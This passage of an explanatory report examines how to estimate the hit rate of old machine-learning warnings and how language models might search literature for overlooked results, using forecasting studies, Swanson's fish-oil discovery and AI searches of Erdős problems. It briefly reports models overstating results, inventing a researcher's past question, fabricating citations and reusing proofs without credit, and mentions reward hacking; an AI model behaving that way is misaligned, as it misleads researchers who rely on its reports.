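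Fifteen of the 19 rows are at level 4 or 5. Later researchers knew the work in seven of those 15 and at least partly overlooked it in five, while the other three are unclear. So good anticipations were not usually overlooked, at least among those people still discuss.

The table can't be used to work out how often the old warnings were right, because it lists 19 warnings that were included because they came true. Four famous mistakes could be added as misses, namely the fear of local minima, the reading of hardness proofs as forecasts, Minsky and Papert's doubts about scaling, and the bias–variance argument against large networks. That would make 19 right out of 23, or 83%, but the count would still leave out warnings that were wrong, had no influence and have been forgotten.

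A high level does not make a warning true, either. Blum and Rivest's theorem about training three-unit networks is as rigorous as anything in the table, but readers who applied it to networks of other sizes still drew wrong conclusions.

### Mapping a whole literature

Hutchinson and Mitchell avoided part of this problem by starting from the old literature. They took the definitions of a fair test that researchers in education and employment proposed between 1966 and 1976 and looked for a machine learning equivalent of each. This let them record definitions with no modern equivalent, which a search that began with modern definitions would have missed.

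Of the 15 entries in their comparison, four match a named modern criterion exactly, including Nancy Cole's from 1973. Another four match if the test scores and outcomes follow a bell-shaped distribution, two are looser relatives, and five have no counterpart. The share of old ideas that came back is 27% if only exact matches count and 67% if looser ones count too. Any study of old warnings will have to decide whether to count loose matches, because few of the warnings describe a modern failure exactly.

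The psychologist Robert Thorndike proposed one of the five unmatched definitions in 1971. Under his definition, the number of people a test selects, divided by the number who would succeed, must be the same in every group. The hiring test described earlier satisfies Cole's definition but fails this one. It selected 56 people from a group where 60 would succeed, a ratio of 0.93, and 38 from a group where 30 would, a ratio of 1.27.

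Richard Darlington showed in the same year how badly such definitions can conflict. He rewrote four of them as rules for how strongly test scores may correlate with group membership. Suppose later success has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test scores. T. Anne Cleary's definition from the 1960s then requires a correlation of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 between group and score. Thorndike's requires 0.2, a third requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the fourth requires zero. The first three agree only if the test predicts success perfectly or if success is unrelated to group.

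The old papers also contain mistakes. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered requiring a test to be equally accurate in every group, both for people who would succeed and for people who would not. They rejected the idea because they thought it could work only if the same share of each group would succeed. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this reasoning is flawed. The hiring test is a counterexample, since it is equally accurate in two groups with different success rates.

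The comparison has limits as a model for counting warnings. Definitions can't come true as predictions can, and a definition that nobody has revived may still be a good one. Hutchinson and Mitchell also chose the papers themselves and knew the modern criteria while they looked for matches. Their topic was narrow enough for two people to cover most of it, which would not be possible for all of machine learning.

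### Scores for long-range forecasts

Other fields have counted how often predictions came true. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. They came from 16 reports, the oldest from 1964, on subjects such as population, energy and space technology. The consultancy Bryce Space and Technology did the study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to trust long-term forecasts. A forecast succeeded if the event occurred no more than 30% of the forecast's span before or after the predicted date, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to occur between 1997 and 2003.

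Of the 435 forecasts the team could check, 152 (35%) succeeded. Forecasts that extended numerical trends did best, at 48%. Forecasts from expert opinion, almost all of them in a single 1964 report, succeeded in 10 of 61 cases (16%).

Nobody could check 326 of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess. The true success rate is therefore between 20%, if all 326 failed, and 63%, if they all succeeded.

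Mullins also concluded that every method did better than random guessing, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time. Her statistical test does not show this, because it assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing unless there was strong evidence to the contrary. Expert opinion passed with a success rate of 17% (after the team had removed some outliers), which is below the rate for guessing.

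In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Open Philanthropy advised against drawing major conclusions from the study it had paid for, mainly because Mullins had treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. Mullins's team marked it wrong because the stations already had them by 1972, although the forecast was not about when they would first have them. Other forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess program qualifies.

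Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked the research firm Arb to score old predictions. He wanted people who had made many predictions but were not famous for being right, as he explains in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022). He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, whose reputations rested on their stories. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and scored every prediction it could find. Most were about a time at least 30 years ahead.

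Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Karnofsky called this record fine but acknowledged having no benchmark for a good rate. Arb also rated how difficult each prediction had been, from things already widely known to things with no trend to go on. The rating matters because a cautious forecaster can score well by making easy predictions. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were easy, such as that there would be no time travel.

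The engineer Dan Luu reached a much gloomier verdict in *Futurist predictions*, which assesses people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Only three had made enough clear predictions for him to calculate a percentage, and they scored 3%, 7% and 10%. The 7% was Ray Kurzweil's. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86%, counting 127 of 147 predictions as correct or essentially correct. Luu went through the Wikipedia list they cited as their source, and the two figures differ because he judged the predictions more strictly. He adds that a futurist who makes 500 predictions and talks only about the 20 that came true will look brilliant despite being right only 4% of the time.

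Luu found that people with deep knowledge of their subject made better predictions. The programmer Steve Yegge, for instance, got about half of his right. But Luu admits that he chose the better forecasters from memory because they had decent records, so his comparison has the same selection bias as a list of vindicated warnings. It is therefore weak evidence that the specialists' warnings in the machine learning papers were reliable.

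Even the number of predictions in a text is uncertain. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had language models repeat part of Arb's work on one newspaper article by Asimov. GPT-4o found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in the article, depending on the run, and a later model, o1, found between 12 and 17. In a typical run, o1 found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb had found and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb. That agreement is probably overstated, since Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's. A study needs a rule for what counts as a single prediction, because splitting one wrong prediction into three lowers the hit rate.

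### Eighty-eight supposed false alarms

In public health and environmental regulation, people usually argue about warnings that critics consider unfounded. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 alleged false alarms and checked each against later scientific reviews. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, presents the results.

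They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. Four cases qualified:

- The United States set out to vaccinate its whole population against swine flu in 1976, but the epidemic never came.
- It required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin from 1977.
- Its regulators were reluctant to allow the irradiation of food.
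- Its agriculture department had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because it expected a blight to return.

About a third of the 88 warnings turned out to be about real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. The rest included warnings that no regulator had acted on and cases where critics had considered only one of several possible harms.

Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare compared with real risks that regulators ignored. They found four false alarms in 88 cases, but this is not the share of health warnings that prove false, because the list included only cases that critics had already complained about, and most came from a few books and articles. A random sample of health warnings could contain a larger or smaller share of false alarms.

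Their definition is also more useful to regulators than to people asking whether warnings are true. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was plainly false, but it does not count as one of the four because no government restricted the vaccine.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised how the study's researchers had decided that a risk was real. According to Cox, they had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria can make a nonexistent risk look real, which could explain why they found so few false alarms.

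Some old warnings about machine learning, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematic thought, have to be scored as undecided. A false alarm may still have been reasonable given what people knew at the time, which a hit rate doesn't measure. In 1976 American health officials knew of no new flu strain that had appeared without a major epidemic following, and in 1989 researchers had seen small networks get stuck in local minima.

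### A study that would give a real estimate

Adding more well-known cases to the score table would repeat the same bias. A real estimate requires researchers to draw papers at random from a complete list, called a sampling frame. The NIPS proceedings from 1987 to 2005 would be a good choice. They cover the early years of one of the field's main conferences, and even the latest papers are old enough for most of their warnings to have come true or failed.

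The researchers should publish their rules before sampling any papers. They might define a warning as a statement that a specified kind of system will fail, or be unable to do something, under specified conditions. "Networks may overfit" would not qualify, because it can hardly turn out false. They would also rate each warning for difficulty, as in Arb's study, so that success on easy warnings would not hide a poor record on hard ones.

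Readers would then copy out every statement in the sampled papers that meets the definition, before anyone looks up what happened later. Hindsight could still affect their reading, but having to record every match would at least stop them from picking only the passages that now look prophetic. A second group should repeat this for some of the papers to see whether it finds the same warnings.

Next, an assistant would rewrite each warning without its author, title or date, and two raters would separately label it "came true", "did not come true" or "undecided". For example, a warning could count as having come true if, by the end of 2025, at least two independent groups had reported the failure in the kind of system described. The raters would still recognise some famous warnings, but most would be obscure.

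The share of verdicts on which the raters agree is a poor measure of how reliable they are, because two people who both say "no" most of the time will often agree by chance. Suppose they judge 60 warnings and each marks 12 as true. They agree on 8 of the hits and on 44 of the misses, so they agree on 52 of 60, or 87%. If each had handed out 12 hits at random, they would have agreed on

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68,

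or 68%. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been. Here that is (0.87 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.58, which is only moderate. A third rater would have to settle the eight disagreements, and the researchers should report how the hit rate changes if all eight go one way or the other.

Repeated warnings are worth reporting both by paper and by distinct claim. If twenty papers in the sample mistakenly warn about local minima, they count as twenty mistakes by the first method and one by the second. The count by paper describes what a reader of the time would have encountered, while the count by claim is more useful to someone deciding which old ideas to test.

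The result would apply only to NIPS papers. The sample would miss Ellis and Lambon Ralph's work on plasticity, Doyle's note on control, and failures that researchers left out of their papers, like the asthma rule. Random samples from journals in psychology and control engineering would show whether warnings from neighbouring fields were right more often.

### How precise the estimate would be

Suppose the study finds 60 warnings and 12 of them came true, a hit rate of 20%. Another random sample would give a somewhat different figure. If the true rate is p, then in about 95% of samples the observed rate will lie within 1.96 standard errors of p. The standard error is the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. The values of p that fit an observed rate of 20% are therefore those for which

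|0.20 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/60).

Solving this for p gives a range from about 12% to 32%. At p = 0.12, the left-hand side is 0.08 and the right-hand side is 0.082, so 12% is just inside the range. At p = 0.10, the left-hand side is 0.10 and the right-hand side is 0.076, so 10% is outside it.

A larger sample narrows the range, but slowly:

| Warnings | Came true | Observed rate | 95% interval |
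|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | 20% | 12% to 32% |
| 240 | 48 | 20% | 15% to 26% |
| 600 | 120 | 20% | 17% to 23% |

If one paper in ten contains a warning that meets the definition, finding 60 warnings would require reading about 600 papers, and finding 600 would require reading about 6,000. A study of 60 warnings could distinguish a hit rate of 20% from 50%, but not from 30%.

These intervals assume that the warnings are independent. If the 60 warnings came in 20 groups of three, and the three in each group were always right or wrong together, the sample would give only as much information as 20 independent warnings. The interval would then run from 8% to 42%.

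Undecided cases could matter even more. If 12 warnings came true, 36 did not and 12 remain undecided, the eventual hit rate in the sample could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, before adjusting for chance. Narrowing that range would require running the missing experiments rather than reading more papers.

The warnings could still be useful even if few were right, because testing one on a current system may take little time or compute. If the true rate is between 12% and 32%, a laboratory that tested every warning would run between three and eight tests for each one that proved right. That would be worthwhile if a test took a day and the failure would otherwise have ruined a month-long training run, but not if each test needed its own training run.

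## Searching the literature for overlooked warnings

Old warnings are worth testing only if someone can find them, and most are in papers that machine learning researchers have no reason to read. Medicine has had the same problem for longer, and the best-known attempt to solve it began with a study of the literature on fish oil.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed from reading alone that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small arteries of the fingers close. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search tool, describes his argument. A few reports on Raynaud's patients mentioned that their blood was unusually viscous and their red blood cells unusually stiff. Other papers, which did not mention Raynaud's, reported that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more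 flexible. Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu (2019), in *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, add that the two groups of papers did not cite each other.

Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge", and the search for them became known as literature-based discovery. In the basic case, one set of papers connects A to B, another connects B to C, and nobody has connected A to C. An open search starts from A and looks for any promising C, while a closed search starts with both A and C and looks for what links them.

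Blocking fits the same pattern, because the warning about spurious features appears only when a reader combines Rescorla and Wagner's rule for animal learning with Sutton and Barto's observation about networks.

Swanson's idea soon had a clinical test. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a trial in which 32 patients took fish oil or olive oil without knowing which. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, benefited. Among them, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil and 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. If fish oil worked no better than olive oil, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in eight.

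The field's most famous success, the link between fish oil and Raynaud's, rests on one small trial. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, cited an early report of the trial as support for his method, but few doctors followed it up. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, found only five papers that mentioned both fish oil and Raynaud's. Three were about text mining, one reported the trial, and one found no significant effect in patients with a disease that often causes Raynaud's.

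### Testing a search on the past

Researchers who automated Swanson's method have almost always tested it by trying to reproduce his earliest findings, according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*. Thilakaratne and colleagues point out that developers who know the answer can adjust a system until it produces that answer, and the system may then do badly on other problems. Swanson's own program, Arrowsmith, passed such tests but missed a link between the hormone somatomedin C and the amino acid arginine.

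A search can also return the right answer among a great many others. Wren used 12.9 million medical records to link any two terms that appeared in the same abstract. The resulting network had 112,805 genes, drugs, diseases and other terms, with an average of about 193 direct links each. A few terms, such as "blood", link to so many others that almost any term is within two steps of most of the network. When Wren ranked the candidates for Raynaud's by how many neighbours they shared with it, fish oil, the right answer, came 1,025th. It came 1,512th on a measure meant to favour more informative links.

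Time-slicing is a fairer test. Researchers give the system only papers published before a cut-off date, then count how many of the links it predicts appear in later papers. *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues, 2019) did this with about 3.3 million abstracts. Its method represents each word by 200 numbers and adjusts them to predict which other words appear nearby. Words used in similar contexts end up with similar numbers, even if they never occur together.

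The team looked for materials that no abstract had yet called "thermoelectric", meaning able to turn heat into electricity, but whose numbers resembled that word's. Intermediate words such as "band gap" and "optoelectronic" provided the connection, as blood viscosity had for Swanson. The team trained 18 models, each on abstracts from before a different year between 2001 and 2018, and took the top 50 materials from each. Within five years, researchers had studied these materials as thermoelectrics at eight times the rate of random materials not yet studied for that purpose, and at three times the rate of random materials with a band gap, which most thermoelectrics need.

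CuGaTe₂, one of the top five materials from the pre-2009 abstracts, first appeared in print as a thermoelectric in 2012 and is now among the best known. Two others followed after eight or nine years. Nobody had studied the remaining two, which contain expensive or toxic elements.

The eightfold figure measures whether scientists later studied a material, not whether it works. In a separate, more direct check using physics calculations, the power factor, an important part of thermoelectric performance, was 3.6 times as high for the top ten candidates as for the average candidate. A search for warnings would need a similar second check, because researchers can study a supposed failure for years and find that it isn't real.

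### Lost solutions to Erdős problems

Language models can read papers instead of counting words, and the clearest evidence of what they can find comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which are still open. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University came across problem 339 there in October 2025 and thought it looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then found solutions to nine more.

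*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI's account, explains why people had missed these solutions to Erdős problems. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, too many to check by hand. A 1984 paper settles problem 515 by proving a more general result in different vocabulary, and it doesn't mention Erdős or his problem. The solution to problem 1043 appears in a brief side comment in a 1961 paper and relies on an earlier paper in German.

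The news was garbled at first. Nusca (2025) recounts in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. The announcement soon disappeared.

In January 2026, Feng, Trinh and colleagues published a larger study, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They gave an AI agent all 700 problems that the site then listed as open, and had people check the most promising answers.

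| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that passed the agent's own check | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |

The agent found published solutions to five of the 13 problems. It solved another four correctly, but people later found earlier solutions in print. Its solutions to the last four seemed new, though two were only partial. The number of seemingly new solutions was once nine, but it fell as people found more earlier work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, still gives an intermediate count of five. Feng and colleagues found that checking the literature took longer than any other step, including checking the mathematics.

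Other people have also overlooked existing results. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto announced what he believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved without help, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Within hours, somebody pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, had to remove one because its answer was already in print. Martin Hairer contributed a problem to First Proof, a test of AI on unpublished mathematics, without remembering that an archived copy of his own website contained a partial proof.

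A search that finds no earlier work is also informative, but less so than one that does. In January 2026 Barreto announced an AI solution to problem 728, and this time an experienced searcher found no earlier solution. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) acknowledges that one may still exist. If half the problems on a list have a forgotten solution and a search finds 80% of those, then a problem for which the search finds nothing still has a 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%, chance of having one. The same caution applies to a team that wants to claim it was the first to discover a failure mode.

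The searches also produced errors. OpenAI reported no invented references in the Erdős search, but GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial results. In another conversation OpenAI described, its output falsely stated that the researcher had once asked the same question on a website and received an answer. Models without a search tool have done much worse. In 2024 Akari Asai and colleagues reported that 78% to 90% of GPT-4o's citations in answers to scientific questions were fabricated.

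### Why warnings are harder to match than theorems

A mathematical problem is stated exactly, so anyone who suspects that an old theorem settles it can try to prove that it does. In the Erdős search, GPT-5 found a 1982 theorem about splitting most of a graph into two sets with no links inside either, and identified the larger set as the object Erdős had asked for. A mathematician can confirm this in a minute.

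The 1990 paper on a digit reader describes a particular network, and no such deduction connects that network with a current vision model. Whether the finding applies to another network depends on conditions that may be missing from the paper because nobody then used anything else. Szegedy and colleagues' small changes to photographs resemble Linden's counterexamples in only some respects, so two careful readers could disagree about whether they are the same failure. Even in mathematics, 50 of the 63 technically correct answers in the January study missed what Erdős had meant, often because the agent had misread a technical term with several accepted meanings.

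The Erdős searches also began with a question. Someone who has just seen a model fail can search for earlier accounts of that failure, which is nearly a closed search. Finding a warning about a failure that nobody has noticed yet is much harder, because there is no question to start from.

### A search procedure

The first kind of search can follow six steps. Loss of plasticity is a useful example because the early work used psychologists' vocabulary.

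| Step | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe | State what goes wrong in ordinary words | "After long practice on some items, a network learns new items less well" |
| 2. Retrieve | Search several fields, using several versions of the description | Papers on the age at which people learn words |
| 3. Extract | Copy out the claim, the system, the conditions and the evidence | Simulated sigmoid networks that kept practising early items while learning late ones |
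| 4. Check | Read the original passage and look for later corrections | The units' outputs had moved close to 0 or 1 |
| 5. Rank | Weigh the evidence, the similarity to current systems, the possible harm and the cost of a test | An explained mechanism, and current models also train for a long time |
| 6. Test | Recreate the conditions in a current model and compare it with a control | Train one network on many tasks in turn, then compare it with a new network on the next task |

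The description in the first step matters most. A search for "loss of plasticity" would miss a paper that uses only "age of acquisition", while a search for "networks stop learning" would return thousands of papers about other problems. A language model can write separate descriptions of the symptom, the suspected cause and what a researcher would measure, and search for each one separately.

In the third step, the conditions on a claim need as much care as the claim itself. Summarising Marcus's work on copying binary numbers as "networks can't generalise" would turn a correct warning into a false one. If the model has to quote the passage, a simple program can confirm that the words are in the paper, but a person still has to judge whether the passage supports the model's summary. Corrections also need checking, as with Rohrs's 1982 paper on adaptive controllers.

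Looking for failures that nobody has noticed requires a general instruction in the first step instead, such as "find every warning specific enough to test." The search then has to cover whole literatures and will return many more irrelevant papers.

### Fifty warnings among 50,000 papers

Suppose 50 of 50,000 old papers contain a true warning that current researchers have missed. A language model screens them all, catches 90% of the true warnings and wrongly flags 5% of the other papers. It returns 45 true warnings and about 2,500 false ones, so its precision is under 2%. A person who spent 20 minutes on each flagged paper would need about 21 working weeks to read them all.

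This happens because there are 999 other papers for every true warning, so wrongly flagging even a small percentage of them produces far more false alarms than there are true warnings. For half the flagged papers to be true warnings, the screen could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of the other papers.

Better screens than the one in the example already exist for medical reviews. In 2025 Christian Cao and colleagues described an AI system that found 96.7% of the studies that belonged in a review and rejected 97.9% of the others. Human reviewers found 81.7% and rejected 98.1%. The next table applies the AI system's rates to the 50,000 papers, along with a second screen with the same error rates but independent mistakes.

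| Screen | True warnings returned | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, as above | 45 | 2,498 | 1.8% |
| Rates from medical reviews | 48 | 1,049 | 4.4% |
| Two independent screens | 41 | 125 | 24% |

The medical rates are probably optimistic for this search, because medical reviewers write exact rules for which studies to include. The third row is optimistic too, since two language models trained on similar text are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A second screen might do better with a different question, such as whether the conditions described in a paper exist in any current system.

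It is also hard to check that a screen catches 90% of the true warnings. In the first example, the screen missed five true warnings among about 47,500 rejected papers, so a random sample of 500 rejected papers would probably include none. Researchers can add papers that they know contain true warnings and count how many the screen catches, but a language model may catch those papers because its training data includes later discussions of them.

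### What cheap experiments change

False alarms matter less when testing a warning costs less than a careful reading. If an AI agent can test a warning for $20, testing everything the first screen flagged costs about $51,000, or $1,130 per true warning. At $5,000 per test, the cost per true warning rises to about $283,000.

Experiments can also give wrong results. If a test confirms 80% of true warnings and 5% of false ones, the same batch of 45 true and 2,500 false warnings yields 36 true confirmations and 125 false ones. Repeating each apparent success with new data and a new random start leaves about 29 true and about 6 false, if the false ones arose by chance rather than from a fault in the test.

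Some failures, such as loss of plasticity in larger language models, appear only after long training, so a short test would miss them. A test on a small system can also confirm a warning that is false for large ones, as a test of the warning about local minima could have done in 1989. A promising warning therefore needs tests at several sizes to show whether the failure shrinks or grows as systems get larger.

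Language models might also help decide which tests to run first. For *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to machine learning programs, half intended to raise the program's score and half to lower it. Five models then predicted the effect of each change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (an R² of 0.49). Its R² was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but only 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. Under a simple statistical model, picking the idea it ranks highest yields about 70% of the gain from the best idea.

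Opus 5.5 slightly exaggerates the effects of changes for someone choosing experiments, who has only its predictions to go on. When it predicts a change of one standard deviation, the real change averages about 0.8 (the R² divided by the slope of Bansal and colleagues' fitted line, 0.49/0.61). Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes because they start from the outcome instead. For example, when a change really improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. Any imperfect forecaster will look too cautious by that standard, because part of every large outcome is unpredictable.

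Other studies test whether language models can predict which of two research ideas will work better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports 63.6% accuracy on unpublished projects, compared with 50% for guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards to train small models for the same task. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) examines whether better forecasts lead to better choices of experiments on a fixed budget.

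All of these forecasts concern benchmark scores, so they are a poor guide to some of the most important failures. Reward hacking raises the score, so a model that correctly predicted the rise would rank the change as an improvement. To rank warnings, the model would have to predict a separate measure of what the designers wanted.

### When the searcher has read the future

Researchers could test a search for warnings by giving a language model papers from before 1995, having it predict which warnings will matter, and comparing its choices with what happened. But a current model has also been trained on later papers. It might select Vasconcelos's thesis because its training data covered adversarial examples, and that success would not show how well it can judge papers whose importance is not yet known.

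A model can use something it has read without giving any sign of it. According to OpenAI's account, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes, and after several wrong arguments it gave an elegant proof of half the answer. They later learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof almost three years earlier. GPT-5 had not mentioned Alon, though GPT-5 Pro found his paper when asked again. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". They searched their agent's written reasoning and found no sign that it had copied the four rediscovered solutions, but they could not rule out that it had absorbed them in training.

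Telling a model to ignore later events is unlikely to remove hindsight bias. Similar instructions hardly helped Fischhoff's students, even though they knew which sentence to disregard. Removing names and dates from the papers helps a little, but a model can still recognise a distinctive experiment. Researchers can estimate the effect of hindsight by comparing a model's accuracy on warnings settled before its training data end with its accuracy on those settled afterwards. Accuracy on the later group is the better guide to future performance.

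A more thorough remedy is to train the model only on text from before the cut-off date, as Tshitoyan and colleagues did with their 18 word models. In 2025 Songrun He and colleagues did the same with a series of language models for financial research, the earliest of which was trained on text available by 1999. Such models contain less information and are worse at reasoning than current ones, partly because there is less old text to train them on. Filtering by date can also fail, since a 1990 paper reprinted in 2010 may have a new introduction that explains why the paper proved important.

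Even if a model is trained only on text from before the cut-off date, the people testing it still have hindsight. They choose the cut-off, the topic and the wording of the question, and may try several versions before reporting one. Tshitoyan and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their test for three other kinds of material.

The safest remedy is to register forecasts in advance. Researchers publish a dated list of warnings, give each a probability and state which result would settle it. Once the outcomes are known, they score each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for a warning that came true and 0 for one that did not. If 20 of 100 warnings come true, somebody who gave every one a 20% chance gets an average score of

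0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16.

Lower is better, so a search shows that it can tell good warnings from bad only if it scores below 0.16.

Registered forecasts take time to resolve, and if developers read a published warning and fix the problem, the warning will look false. Testing models that were already in use on the date of registration avoids this and gives an answer sooner.

### Searching this month's papers

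A model screening new papers can't have read later literature about them, and researchers can ask the authors for missing details or run their code. But there are many papers to screen. arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October 2026, according to *Times Higher Education* (*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, November 2026). If one in a thousand contained an important warning that its readers would miss, the first screen described above would return about 38 true warnings and 2,100 false alarms every month. Reading all the flagged papers would occupy four or five people full-time. If submissions doubled without adding any true warnings, fewer than 1% of flagged papers would contain one.

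The submissions cover every subject on arXiv, from algebra to astrophysics, so leaving some out would save work. Filtering by the kind of system described is safer than keeping only machine learning papers, because warnings also appear in neighbouring fields. Such a filter would keep papers about any device or animal that adjusts itself from feedback, since these could be relevant, and exclude most papers on the properties of galaxies.

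An easier way to start is to search older papers whenever someone reports a new failure. That produces perhaps a few dozen candidates, which one person can read in a day or two. The Erdős searches best support this use. *From Solvers to Research* reports that by the end of June 2026, a public record of AI work on the Erdős problems listed literature searches for 77 of them. It also listed 24 problems where comparable earlier work was found only after an AI system had produced a result. The record is selective and doesn't count failed attempts, so these numbers are not success rates, but for those 24 problems a search before the announcement would have been worthwhile.

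Those searches depended on Bloom's list, which gave each problem a number, a clear statement and a place for comments. There is no well-known list of overlooked warnings. Such a list could give each claim in plain words, with its conditions, the original passage and any test results. Bloom's experience suggests that labelling a claim "untested" would be risky, because readers could think nobody had ever tested it. An entry would be clearer if it said who had looked for a test, where and when.
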